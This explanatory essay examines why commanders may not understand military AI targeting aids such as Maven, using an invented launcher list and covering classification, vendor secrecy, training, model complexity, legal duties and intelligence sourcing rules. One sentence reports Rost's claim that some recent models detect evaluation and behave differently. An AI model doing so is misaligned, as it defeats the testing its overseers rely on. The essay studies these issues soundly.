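# Four sources of opacity in military AI: classification, vendor secrecy, lack of technical training and model complexity

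## Four reasons a military AI system can be hard to understand

In writing on artificial intelligence, opacity means a person's inability to know how or why a system produced its output. In military AI, that person is often a commander, who must act on the output and answer for the result. Opacity can have four causes. The state may have classified the data and sources behind the output. The company that made the system may keep its workings secret. The commander may lack the technical training to interpret the information available. Or the model may be too complex for anyone to understand, whatever their access or training. One system can have all four problems at once, and they look the same on a screen, although a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

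The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that it began in 2017 as an attempt to identify objects in drone footage and has since grown into a system for targeting and managing battles. In September 2026, a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton, for *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Many questions about opacity in the American forces therefore concern one company's product, whose users differ widely in rank and training.

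### How a decision aid works

Maven is a decision aid, meaning software that gives a commander assessments, target lists or plans but does not itself act. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction. It covers only cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, and excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds. The tasks it lists include mapping enemy forces, choosing artillery targets and forecasting political unrest.

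Building such a system starts with training data, the examples from which a model learns. For software that finds objects in pictures, these are images in which people have labeled patches with terms such as "truck", "launcher" or "empty field". Maven's image software learned from millions of labeled images, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. During training, the model predicts a label, and a training program measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that its prediction for the same image would be slightly better next time. After many rounds, the weights capture whatever patterns in the images helped to sort them. Because engineers don't write rules such as "a launcher has eight wheels", nobody can open the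 finished model and look them up.

The choice of training examples matters because a model tends to fail in settings unlike the ones it learned from. Probasco and colleagues illustrate this with overhead photographs of flooded buildings. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work as well over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different, and its users might not notice that it was doing worse.

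A military customer can have an existing model fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised body of data. This changes the model's weights again. Probasco and colleagues note that the American company Scale AI markets its chatbot Donovan as one it can fine-tune on classified government data. For the large language models now in wide use (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and compose written answers), training on classified data seems to have lagged behind the marketing. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report from MIT Technology Review in March 2026, describes such training as a plan. Until then these models could process classified material but could not be trained on it.

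When a decision aid reads live intelligence, the software searches a database at the moment of use and gives the documents it finds to the model, which computes an answer from them. The documents stay in the database, where someone can trace them, correct them or withhold them from a user without permission. Information that a model has learned is spread across its weights, so there is no separate document to withhold. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington research institute, worries that a model trained on secrets might reveal an agent's name to a soldier with no right to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same report.

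Users see a military AI system through its interface. Maven's draws on more than 150 sources and puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to a Tom's Hardware report on Palantir's public demonstrations. Another component proposes which weapon to assign to each target. Operators can also type questions to a language model. In April 2026 this was still Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon planned to replace it after a dispute over limits on its use. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a specialist told Scientific American that Claude sits "on top" of existing software and has no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

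An analyst then checks the system's output against other evidence, and a commander approves or refuses the strike. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon prelomio*, tportal's Croatian account of Reuters reporting. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Tom's Hardware repeats a claim that about 20 people in one army corps now match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time, which would leave little time to ask where a score came from. This is a rough estimate, since nothing shows that the corps works at the maximum rate.

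### Classified information and a list of launchers

Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and rank alone does not entitle anyone to see it. A clearance means that the government has checked a person's background and decided to trust them with information up to a certain level. The United States has three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Within a level, some information is further restricted to a compartment, typically covering one intelligence source or one method of collection, and only people with specific approval may see it. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person requires it for their work, a condition called need to know. A general with a top-secret clearance may therefore have no right to learn which agent reported a convoy.

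Access rules also delay technical staff within the armed forces. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, worked with a data owner that did not trust an AI engineer to download the information, so it shipped a laptop with the programs already installed. Other approvals took weeks while one office after another said the decision was not theirs to make.

In an invented case, a commander receives a ranked list of twelve suspected missile launchers, each with a map position, an image and a score between 0 and 1. Site 1 scores highest, at 0.91. Site 2 scores 0.88, up from 0.55 yesterday. Site 4 scores 0.84 and Site 7 only 0.62, although their images look much the same. Site 9 lies under camouflage netting. A company trained the model on commercial images, then fine-tuned a copy on classified satellite imagery inside a government facility. The model also uses live intelligence,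 such as intercepted radio traffic and reports from agents, to score each site. An analyst looked over the list before sending it to the commander.

The case is plausible. *ИИ в деле*, a Russian-language digest of American press reports on haqqin.az, lists missile launchers among the things Maven can find, though a digest like this is a weak source.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Much of the discussion of opacity goes back to a 2016 article by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three forms of it in machine learning. The first is deliberate concealment, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes as "intentional corporate or state secrecy". The second is technical illiteracy, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill that most people lack. The third comes from the way learned models compute. *Data over dialogue* (2025),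 a paper on AI in medicine, quotes Burrell on the mismatch between mathematical optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A person deciding whether a picture shows a launcher weighs a few features they can name, such as wheels, length and tracks in the mud, whereas a model may combine thousands of quantities, most of which correspond to nothing people have a word for.

Burrell argued that people confused these forms of opacity, and she advised identifying the form before choosing a remedy. In *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher admitted to having confused them himself and matched each with a response. To address secrecy, lawmakers can loosen secrecy laws or appoint auditors to examine what those laws protect. To address a lack of technical knowledge, schools can teach programming and specialist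 journalists can explain the systems in plain terms. Neither response helps when human and machine reasoning don't match, and the only solution he saw to that problem was to redesign the system. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs the problems with nearly the same responses and adds that redesign may reduce accuracy, since a model that people can interpret may be less accurate than one they cannot.

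*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* gives a more hopeful view, in which software that explains its own outputs could help with both illiteracy and mismatch, making it less urgent to tell the two apart. Military conditions give some reason to doubt this. Explanations for object detection, the technique behind target recognition, depend heavily on the model, the training data and the setting, and they often get worse when the data change, according to a separate War on the Rocks article (2025). Enemies change the data on purpose by moving, hiding and building decoys. Burrell's advice would also still apply, because a commander would need to know whether an explanation puts a known calculation into plain words or guesses at one that nobody can follow.

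### Why secrecy needs splitting in two

The phrase "corporate or state secrecy" groups companies with governments. That does little harm when the person affected is a citizen with a bad credit score or a place on a no-fly list, since either way an organisation refuses to explain itself. Danaher finds two motives for such refusals. Companies want to protect valuable products, as Google does with its search ranking, and both companies and governments fear that people who knew the method would game it. The second motive partly explains military classification, because an enemy who knew which images were used to train a model that detects launchers could work out which disguises would defeat it. Classification also protects agents who send in reports.

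In the launcher case, the state keeps the satellite imagery and intelligence reports secret, while the company keeps secret the design, the original training data and the results of its own tests. Under the plan that The Decoder describes, the government would keep ownership of its data, training would take place in accredited data centres, and company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. A court that ordered the company to open all its files would then learn nothing about the agent's report, and even a commander with every clearance would not gain access to the company's tests. The two kinds of secrecy also differ in law and in what a buyer can do about them, so it is better to use "classification" for the state's legal restriction and "vendor secrecy" for a company's withholding of its model, data, tests or instructions as commercial property.

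The "double black box" is a related idea that also involves two barriers, but it draws them differently. In Just Security, a law and policy journal, the term refers to classified government decisions that rest on AI nobody can explain. It comes from a book that the Social Science Research Council summarises as being about democratic accountability. The term suits that subject because, to the public, a commander is inside one of the boxes. But the commander has no access to the company's files or to some of the state's classified compartments, and so needs a finer division of the barriers.

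### The removal test

A source of opacity is responsible for a gap in understanding if removing it alone would close the gap. Chesterman (2020) reasons in much the same way in the law paper *Through a Glass, Darkly*. Experts can explain a system that is merely too technical for laypeople, and an order to produce information can reveal the workings of one that its owner keeps secret, but some systems stay opaque after both.

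In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but Rost calls the barrier legal because any reviewer with statistical training could assess the method if given access. For the most capable recent models, Rost holds that even full access to weights and training logs is not enough to assess them, partly because some of them detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

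On the launcher list, take first the jump in Site 2's score. The commander wants to know what new evidence lies behind it, and the screen shows only that a restricted report arrived overnight. Admit the commander to the right compartment, change nothing else, and the answer appears: one agent saw one covered vehicle, four days ago. Classification was responsible. A course in statistics would not have helped, and the company never had the report. (Why that report was worth 0.33 to the model is another question.)

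The doubt about Site 9 concerns netting. Before the sale, the company tested its model on vehicles under nets and found that four in ten of the "launchers" it reported were something else, but the company treats the results as its own property. The source of opacity here is vendor secrecy, because one page from the company would fill the gap without anyone needing a new clearance or more training. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a civilian counterpart, in which vendors to governments resist disclosing how they validated a system and so keep others from finding its flaws.

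The commander takes the 0.91 beside Site 1 for a 91 per cent chance that the site holds a launcher. In fact the scores only rank the sites, as the user manual on the commander's desk explains. The source of opacity here is lack of technical training, because the information is available and a few days of instruction would teach the commander how to read the score.

The commander's last question is why Site 4 ranks so far above Site 7 when the pictures look alike. Suppose the state grants every clearance, the company hands over the model's weights, and the commander has a doctorate in machine learning. The commander could then recompute both scores exactly and still not be able to say what about Site 4 made it score higher. The remaining source of opacity is the model's complexity. It is the only one of the four that nobody can remove from an existing model while leaving everything else unchanged,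 because a simpler model would be a different model and might produce a different list. In practice, testing for complexity means removing the other three sources and checking whether the question is still unanswered.

The questions have clear answers because each was written to involve only one source of opacity. The test can mislead when two sources hide the same fact.

### Opaque to whom

Opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system. The doctorate changed what the commander could learn from the weights, and the compartment changed what they could learn about Site 2. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Burrell's point that opacity can belong to users as well as to systems, and adds that even competent people may fail to follow a model in practice because it has too many connections to inspect. Under the removal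 test, that failure counts as complexity because further training would not fix it.

The analyst who sent the commander the launcher list may understand it better than the commander does. Analysts work with raw imagery and reports every day, and this analyst may be cleared for the compartmented intelligence behind Site 2 but forbidden to discuss it with the commander, who has to decide. Neither of them can see the company's test results.

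The company's engineer is in nearly the opposite position. The engineer can inspect the original training data and the tests on netting, and knows what a score means, but has no clearance and so has never seen the classified images that changed the model or the reports it now processes. The engineer may also not know why the model produced a particular ranking, because many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, as The Forge, an Australian defence publication, points out. Knowledge of a system may also be spread across several companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the platforms and cloud services that hosted Anthropic's Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Knowledge of the whole arrangement was therefore divided among at least three firms and the Pentagon.

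An outside evaluator, such as an academic or a parliamentary adviser, may understand machine learning better than anyone else involved but have almost nothing to examine. Another paper with the title *Through a Glass, Darkly*, this one on transparency in military AI, predicts that these systems will remain highly classified and that this will keep outside evaluation difficult. Contracts are also hard to get. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the news site The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, including a contract that covers OpenAI's deployment on a classified network. In September 2026 it was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other three companies.

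## What a commander may need to understand

The commander asked four questions about the launcher list and could also have asked what people had trained the model to find. For example, the people who labeled the company's images might have counted trucks carrying spare missiles as launchers. Each of these five questions calls for a different kind of understanding.

| Kind of understanding | What the commander knows | On the launcher list |
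|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | What evidence an output rests on, how good it is and how old | One agent's four-day-old sighting raised Site 2's score |
| Design | What people built, trained and instructed the system to do, and what they have changed since | "Launcher" includes trucks carrying spare missiles |
| Limits | The conditions under which the system works and those under which it fails | Under netting, four in ten reported launchers were something else |
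| Reading the output | What a score, ranking or sentence does and does not mean | 0.91 puts Site 1 at the top but is not a 91 per cent chance |
| Reasons | Why the system gave this output in this case and not another | What put Site 4 ahead of Site 7 |

A commander can understand any one of the five without the other four. Someone with the right clearance can open the agent's report on Site 2 and see how little it contains, yet know nothing about nets, labels or scores. Someone who has read the development records knows about the spare-missile trucks, but those records may leave out error rates and cannot contain a report that arrived last night. A warning card reading "unreliable under netting" is enough to make a commander cautious about Site 9, even if they don't know why nets confuse the model. Someone who has taken a short course on scores knows that 0.91 only ranks Site 1 above Site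 2, but not what is at either place.

A commander can know the reason for a model's score without knowing other things needed to judge it. Suppose a tool could show, correctly, that Site 4 outscored Site 7 because of wheel tracks leading up to Site 4. (Whether any existing tool could do this reliably is a separate problem.) The commander might still not know that the photograph is nine days old, that the model often mistakes farm trucks' tracks for a launcher's, or that a gap of 0.22 between two scores is ordinary for this software.

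These kinds of understanding support one another. A tester who knows the design has a better idea of where to look for limits, and a change in design can make knowledge of limits out of date. The company measured the four-in-ten error rate before the government fine-tuned its own copy of the model. That copy's error rate could be higher or lower, and nobody will know until someone tests it.

### How other writers divide the subject

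Debates about autonomous weapons at the United Nations mostly use two terms, predictability and understandability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says the idea is that "AI should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons. The institute's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), acknowledged "significant ambiguity" about what either word meant.

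Marijan's 2025 paper on transparency in military AI, which has the same title as Chesterman's, explains Holland Michel's definitions more fully. Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it accounts for what the human can grasp and does not imply that the machine is an agent. A system is predictable in the technical sense if it behaves as its tests and training data would lead people to expect, and in the operational sense if its users can anticipate what it will do. Of the five kinds, predictability mainly concerns limits, while understandability covers design, reading the output and reasons. Neither term obviously covers sourcing, since software could behave exactly as it did in testing, for reasons anyone could follow, while relying on a single old report.

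Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers a narrower group of people. She sets aside opacity that comes from concealment or from users who cannot follow what they receive, and asks what skilled people with full access can still fail to know. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output.
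- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

As an example of a failure that only run transparency would reveal, Creel describes telescopes carried by balloons high into the atmosphere, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the hardware and corrupt the measurements. Someone could read every line of the code without finding the fault. For a structural failure, she describes astronomers who ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

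For the launcher list, run transparency would cover part of sourcing. It would show which files the software read overnight and whether a fault had damaged any of them, but not whether the agent was trustworthy. Creel also explains how a person can trace every step of a small neural network and predict its answer without learning why it gets the answer right or how much each part contributed. The commander who recomputed the scores for Sites 4 and 7 was in that position. Creel concludes that one form of transparency doesn't guarantee another and that a single form can be enough for a particular purpose, and both points also apply to commanders.

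The form of understanding a person needs depends partly on their job. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) separates the people around a system by role, using the example of software that scores loan applicants. Operators enter data and receive scores, executors use the scores to make decisions, examiners audit the system and creators build it. Operators mostly need to know what the system does, while executors and examiners need to know why. An official who doesn't know that a score of 0.794 means high risk cannot decide properly on the loan, but a programmer might never need to interpret an individual score. In a headquarters, the analyst is roughly an operator, the commander an executor and a military lawyer an examiner.

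Zednik's "why" is broader than the commander's question about Site 4. To answer it, someone has to show that the system's outputs track the right feature of the world, which Zednik describes as "looking out" at the environment rather than "looking inside" the system. He illustrates this with a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. Photographers had taken the friendly tanks in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, so the network was sorting pictures by weather, and its answers were right only until the weather changed. An officer deciding whether to fire or a war crimes investigator would want to know this, because the faulty reason also shows when the system is likely to fail.

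*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) describes how specialists explain the same model independently, so their explanations can contradict one another. It proposes that people keep a single record up to date for as long as the model is in use. Without one, a commander and an investigator could each be given a plausible explanation of the launcher model and have no way to tell which was correct.

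### What official principles ask for

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 (Lopez, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operational methods, with auditable data sources and documentation. Most of this concerns how a system is designed. The reference to operational methods might cover a system's limits, but "data sources" seems to mean the data used to build a system, not the evidence behind a particular target.

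In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on military AI that uses similar language. According to Marijan, 54 states had endorsed it by January 2025. They agreed that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Marijan calls this internal transparency, because it informs a military's own people but not outsiders.

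NATO's 2021 principle of "explainability and traceability" calls only for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review procedures, although its title suggests that the reasons for an output should be available. The British principle of "understanding", from 2022, requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems "and their outputs", and comes closest to requiring that people be able to read the output. None of these texts expressly requires anyone to know the evidence behind a particular output or the reasons for it. The American, NATO and British principles all depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and the texts that refer to "relevant" people don't specify whether commanders are included.

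The American principle still stood in October 2026, though the politics around it had changed. In January the Pentagon published a new AI strategy that redefined "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to Defense One (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared an end to "equitable AI", in remarks carried by Air University, the US Air Force's college. "Equitable" and "traceable" were both among the five principles of 2020. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described responsible AI in *Artificial Intelligence* as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles".

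However, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports the auditors' finding that military AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The auditors also found that the Pentagon's AI office, which oversees responsible AI across the department, had trouble with collaboration and staffing in that work. The office counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, so even a small shortage of qualified staff would affect many systems.

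NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, and the British defence ministry used its own principles as the basis for a directive on dependable AI that year. Either may have changed since then.

### Is approval without understanding a decision?

None of these principles explains why a commander should understand a list that is usually right. The most common answer is an argument that a person who approves something without understanding it has not decided anything:

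1. Before an attack, the law requires a commander to judge whether the target is a military one and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.
2. Approving the attack counts as a decision only if the approval rests on that judgment.
3. To judge, the commander must weigh the grounds for believing that the target is what it appears to be against the grounds for doubt.
4. When a decision aid supplies those grounds, a commander who does not understand its output cannot weigh them.
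5. A commander who approves without understanding has therefore not decided, and has only signed the software's result.

Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, a short commentary, applies the conclusion to autonomous systems without qualification. It argues that if nobody can reconstruct why such a system selected a target, commanders cannot exercise the "reasonable judgment" that the law requires. A 2023 US directive similarly requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive covers weapons but not decision aids, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it.

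It is hard to deny that approval must rest on judgment, since a commander who signed every list unread would be deciding nothing. But it doesn't follow that a commander who lacks understanding can't weigh the grounds for approval, because there are different things to understand. A commander who has no idea why Site 4 outscored Site 7 can still weigh grounds for and against when rejecting Site 9 because of the netting, or ordering a new photograph of Site 2 because the sighting is old.

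Commanders also act on human advice that they cannot explain. An experienced analyst may be sure that a shape is a launcher but unable to say why. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, responds to this comparison in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He argues that people can identify, understand and learn from a human's errors, whereas with AI it may be impossible to find out what went wrong in time, or at all. That is a good reason for caution, but it mainly concerns what happens after a mistake and doesn't show that the commander who relied on the software failed to make a decision.

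Boothby also asks whether reliance on an unexplained output taints a human decision. He answers that commanders may assume the systems their state issues are lawful, provided they stay within the restrictions in the state's legal review and instructions for use. This settles whether a commander may use the launcher software, but the commander still has to judge whether Site 2 holds a launcher tonight.

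### Which kinds a decision requires

One answer is that a commander needs to know the reasons for a system's output in every case. The tank story is the best support for this, because the network passed every test by responding to clouds rather than tanks. A commander who could see that would stop using it. Boothby similarly asks whether good test results are enough if a system might be reaching right answers for wrong reasons that later produce disastrous answers.

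This answer would rule out any decision aid whose reasons commanders could not learn even with technical training and full access, however well people had tested it. It also assumes that commanders have time to consider the reasons, but at Maven's maximum rate they would have very little. In the tank story, a tester with photographs taken in different weather could have found the fault before any commander saw the system.

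The philosopher Nathan Wood takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2024 paper that Marijan discusses, he argues that explanations are more useful to the people who design and repair a system than to its users. He says a commander needs to know "when it will function correctly and when it won't", and to respond accordingly. He thinks this is enough for ethical and legal use. He also warns that explanations could do harm, because users who know that a system provides them may assume that it makes fewer mistakes, and pay less attention to their training and to how they work with it.

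Wood requires commanders to know a system's limits. They also need to know the source and age of its evidence, because a system can work perfectly within its limits on evidence that is four days old. An Israeli colonel quoted by Marijan comes closer to combining the two. He was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability", meaning that he wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. Commanders also need to know how to read the output. One who believes that a score of 0.91 means a 91 per cent chance may know all about nets and agents and still give the score far too much weight.

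Marijan's first reservation is that users need to know what a system's reported accuracy is based on, since an accuracy rate from one setting may mean little in another. The second is that after a possible war crime, investigators need some explanation of the output to find out whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault. Both points are compatible with Wood's argument, because the commander needs to know the basis of the accuracy rate before using the system and an investigator needs the explanation afterwards.

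*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) finds no explicit ban on opaque AI in the law of armed conflict, but it identifies a series of legal duties that depend on foresight. These become "difficult if not impossible" to fulfil if a weapon remains fully opaque.

Some of the duties apply before a state adopts a weapon. It must not use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. People reviewing an AI system need evidence that it will still make the distinction in real conditions, which often differ from its training data. They cannot list every way a complex model might fail, so Kwik and Van Engers suggest that states consider what measurable standard of reliability would be acceptable.

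Before an attack, the commander must weigh the civilian harm that it "may be expected to cause" against the military advantage "anticipated". A commander who cannot foresee how a weapon will behave has no basis for either estimate. But the law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith, and Kwik and Van Engers ask commanders for "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation", including how the enemy might interfere with it, rather than the ability to trace the model's calculations. Designers and testers should find a weapon's weaknesses earlier and tell its users about them. When a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, one of the main causes was that its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses. Its operators therefore didn't know about faults they could have guarded against.

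After an attack that may have broken the law, the state must investigate, prevent a repeat and, in serious cases, prosecute. Knowing why the weapon acted as it did matters most at this stage. If nobody can find out why it struck a civilian, a court will struggle to establish that its user intended or could have foreseen the result. Kwik and Van Engers point out that opacity could then protect users and designers from blame by keeping them ignorant.

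On this account, a lack of transparency breaches the law when it prevents a state from reviewing a weapon, a commander from foreseeing its effects or an investigator from finding the cause of a violation. A weapon whose inner workings nobody understands might still be lawful if people understood well enough how its behaviour changed with its inputs. The analysis covers physical weapons and explicitly excludes digital systems that support tactical decisions, so applying it to the launcher list extends it beyond its stated scope. Commanders' duty to take account of all the intelligence available to them seems to apply even more directly to such a list. For a decision aid, that means asking where its information came from.

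Boothby favours a third answer, that the required understanding depends on the system's task. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds according to a system's function and the consequences of failure. Most uses of force would need a high score, and a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need ten out of ten. Holland Michel similarly asks what level of understanding is appropriate in a given instance of use. Software that predicts when a truck needs new tyres needs less scrutiny than software that selects the truck as a target.

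A commander can't tell from a score out of ten which kind of understanding is missing. A spare-parts forecast might score seven because nobody knows the reasons for it, and a list of launchers might score seven because nobody has dated its evidence. According to Marijan, the US National Academies distinguish a display that shows users what a system is doing now from an explanation of why it acted as it did. They consider explanations most practical when there is time to examine the system.

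For the launcher list, the middle answer is the most convincing, if the commander also learns how to read the output as well as its sourcing and limits. All three bear directly on whether to approve a site, and a commander can use them in the time available. The model's reasons would also help, but testers and investigators can make better use of them. The commander depends on the testers to find the system's limits. If they have photographed launchers only on sunny days, the commander's knowledge of those limits will be wrong, and nobody at headquarters will be able to tell.

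All three answers assume that a person approves each target. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If software began an attack while a person watched, it's possible that nobody would read the agent's report on Site 2 before the strike. The commander's main decision would be the earlier one to switch the system on in that area, and they would have to base it almost entirely on design and limits.

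## Classified training data and sources

On the launcher list, classification kept one fact from the commander: Site 2's score had jumped because of a single agent's report. Governments can also classify the images a model learned from and the results of their own tests. Suppose the army has since tested its fine-tuned copy of the launcher model on vehicles under nets and has classified the error rate. Each person's access would then look roughly like this:

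| | Classified training images | Agent's report behind Site 2 | Army's test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Probably cleared, but has little use for them | Shut out | Probably cleared, if someone sends them |
| Staff analyst | Works with similar images | May be cleared, but cannot pass it on | Probably cleared, if someone sends them |
| Ally | Shut out unless the United States releases them | Shut out | Usually shut out |
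| Vendor's engineers | Shut out, except for a few with clearances | Shut out | Shut out, except for a few with clearances |
| Outside evaluator | Shut out | Shut out | Shut out |

The army has good reason to classify its test results, since an enemy could use them, like the training images, to choose a disguise. The commander could also use them to decide which sites to check twice, but they may stay in a test office because nobody thought to send them on. In that case the commander lacks them because of an oversight, not classification. Classification does keep them from the company's engineers, who might have been able to fix the fault.

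The secrecy of training data matters even less to the commander, and mostly hinders people with the skills to analyze the data. Someone who spent an evening looking through 40,000 satellite images would learn very little, but an evaluator could use software to count the images that show snow and discover that the model was trained on hardly any.

Classification can keep intelligence reports from allies. Under guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, a report can carry a marking that names the countries allowed to receive it. Other countries may not receive the report in any form unless the agency that produced it consents. As a result, a foreign officer might see only eleven of the twelve sites that the commander in the same headquarters sees.

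### How intelligence reports deal with hidden sources

Long before intelligence agencies had AI, readers of their reports often had to judge evidence without knowing where it came from. An American agency can keep control of a report by marking it ORCON, for "originator control". ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* limits the marking to certain cases, such as a report that would let an enemy identify a source and take countermeasures. Recipients can share the report within their own agency and with their headquarters, but they need the originator's permission to pass it to most other people or to take "investigative, operational, or legal action" based on it.

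If the report behind Site 2's score has this marking, a commander who strikes the site because the score rose may be breaking the rule. The guidance doesn't discuss AI, so it is unclear whether relying on a score counts as acting on the report behind it.

Originators have three days to review a request to share a report, and they can usually extend that to about a week. In urgent cases, such as a military operation, they have 24 hours. A separate emergency rule covers imminent threats to life that require an answer in under eight hours, but a mobile launcher could leave before even that deadline.

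Originators also have to separate their findings from how they obtained them. One way is to write a tearline, a passage that readers can detach and share at a lower classification. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires the lowest classification level that still protects the source. For Site 2, the originator might write in the tearline that a launcher may have been there four days ago. The commander would then know how old the evidence was without learning anything about the agent.

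ODNI's directive *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) sets out how analysts must describe their sources. Numbered endnotes identify each source and give its date and classification. If an endnote would be more highly classified than the text it supports, analysts can leave out details, as long as a reader with the right access could still find the source. Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short account of how far to trust the source. It can cover the age of the information, the chance that an enemy planted it, the source's access to events and any motive to mislead. The directive strongly encourages analysts to summarize the sources as a whole, noting which ones agree and which matter most to the conclusions.

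A descriptor for Site 2 could read: "One untested source with a view of the road saw one covered vehicle four days ago. No other source confirms this." It would give the commander nearly everything useful in the report without naming anyone.

A companion directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires analysts to distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Each expression of likelihood has a fixed range, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Confidence can depend on the number and quality of sources. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write that Site 2 likely holds a launcher, and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the judgment rests on one sighting. The launcher model produces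 only the figure 0.88, which is neither a likelihood nor a confidence level.

ICD 203 also requires analysts to state how a major judgment differs from what they published before. An analyst who changed their mind about Site 2 overnight would have had to explain why.

These rules may not give a headquarters the sources when it needs them. ICD 206 covers only product types that intelligence agencies have designated, and it defines a product as something that an agency's analysts created and the agency reviewed, so it probably doesn't cover a list compiled by an army's software. During a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency can also publish a covered product without full sourcing and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days, by which time only investigators would have much use for the sources.

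ODNI has begun to adapt the rules to AI. Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard covers how analysts cite AI-generated reports, although it concerns public and commercial data. Babel Street, a company that sells data tools to governments, published a sample citation that names the chatbot and includes the user's question. The citation does not show what evidence the chatbot's answer rests on. *ICS 206–01*, a blog post summarizing the standard, claims that analysts must also document training data and model parameters, but a blog summary is weak evidence of what the standard requires.

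### Why training data cannot have a source note

Software can record which files it passes to the model, so it can attach a source note to anything it looks up. Each file may already have a date, markings and a descriptor, and the screen can show as much of this beside the score as the user's clearance allows. American agencies have written some of the necessary rules. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* covers requests for originator-controlled files from "Persons or NPEs" (non-person entities, such as programs).

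A note of this kind would show what the model received, but not how much it affected the output. An analyst can measure the effect by removing the agent's report and running the model again with everything else unchanged. If Site 2 falls back to 0.55, the report caused the rise.

Nobody can do the same with a training image, because the model no longer looks at it. During fine-tuning, the training program changes the weights a little at a time:

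new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error

The slope shows how the error on the current images would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on the old weights, which depend on every image the program has already used. An image used early in training affects how the model responds to all the later ones.

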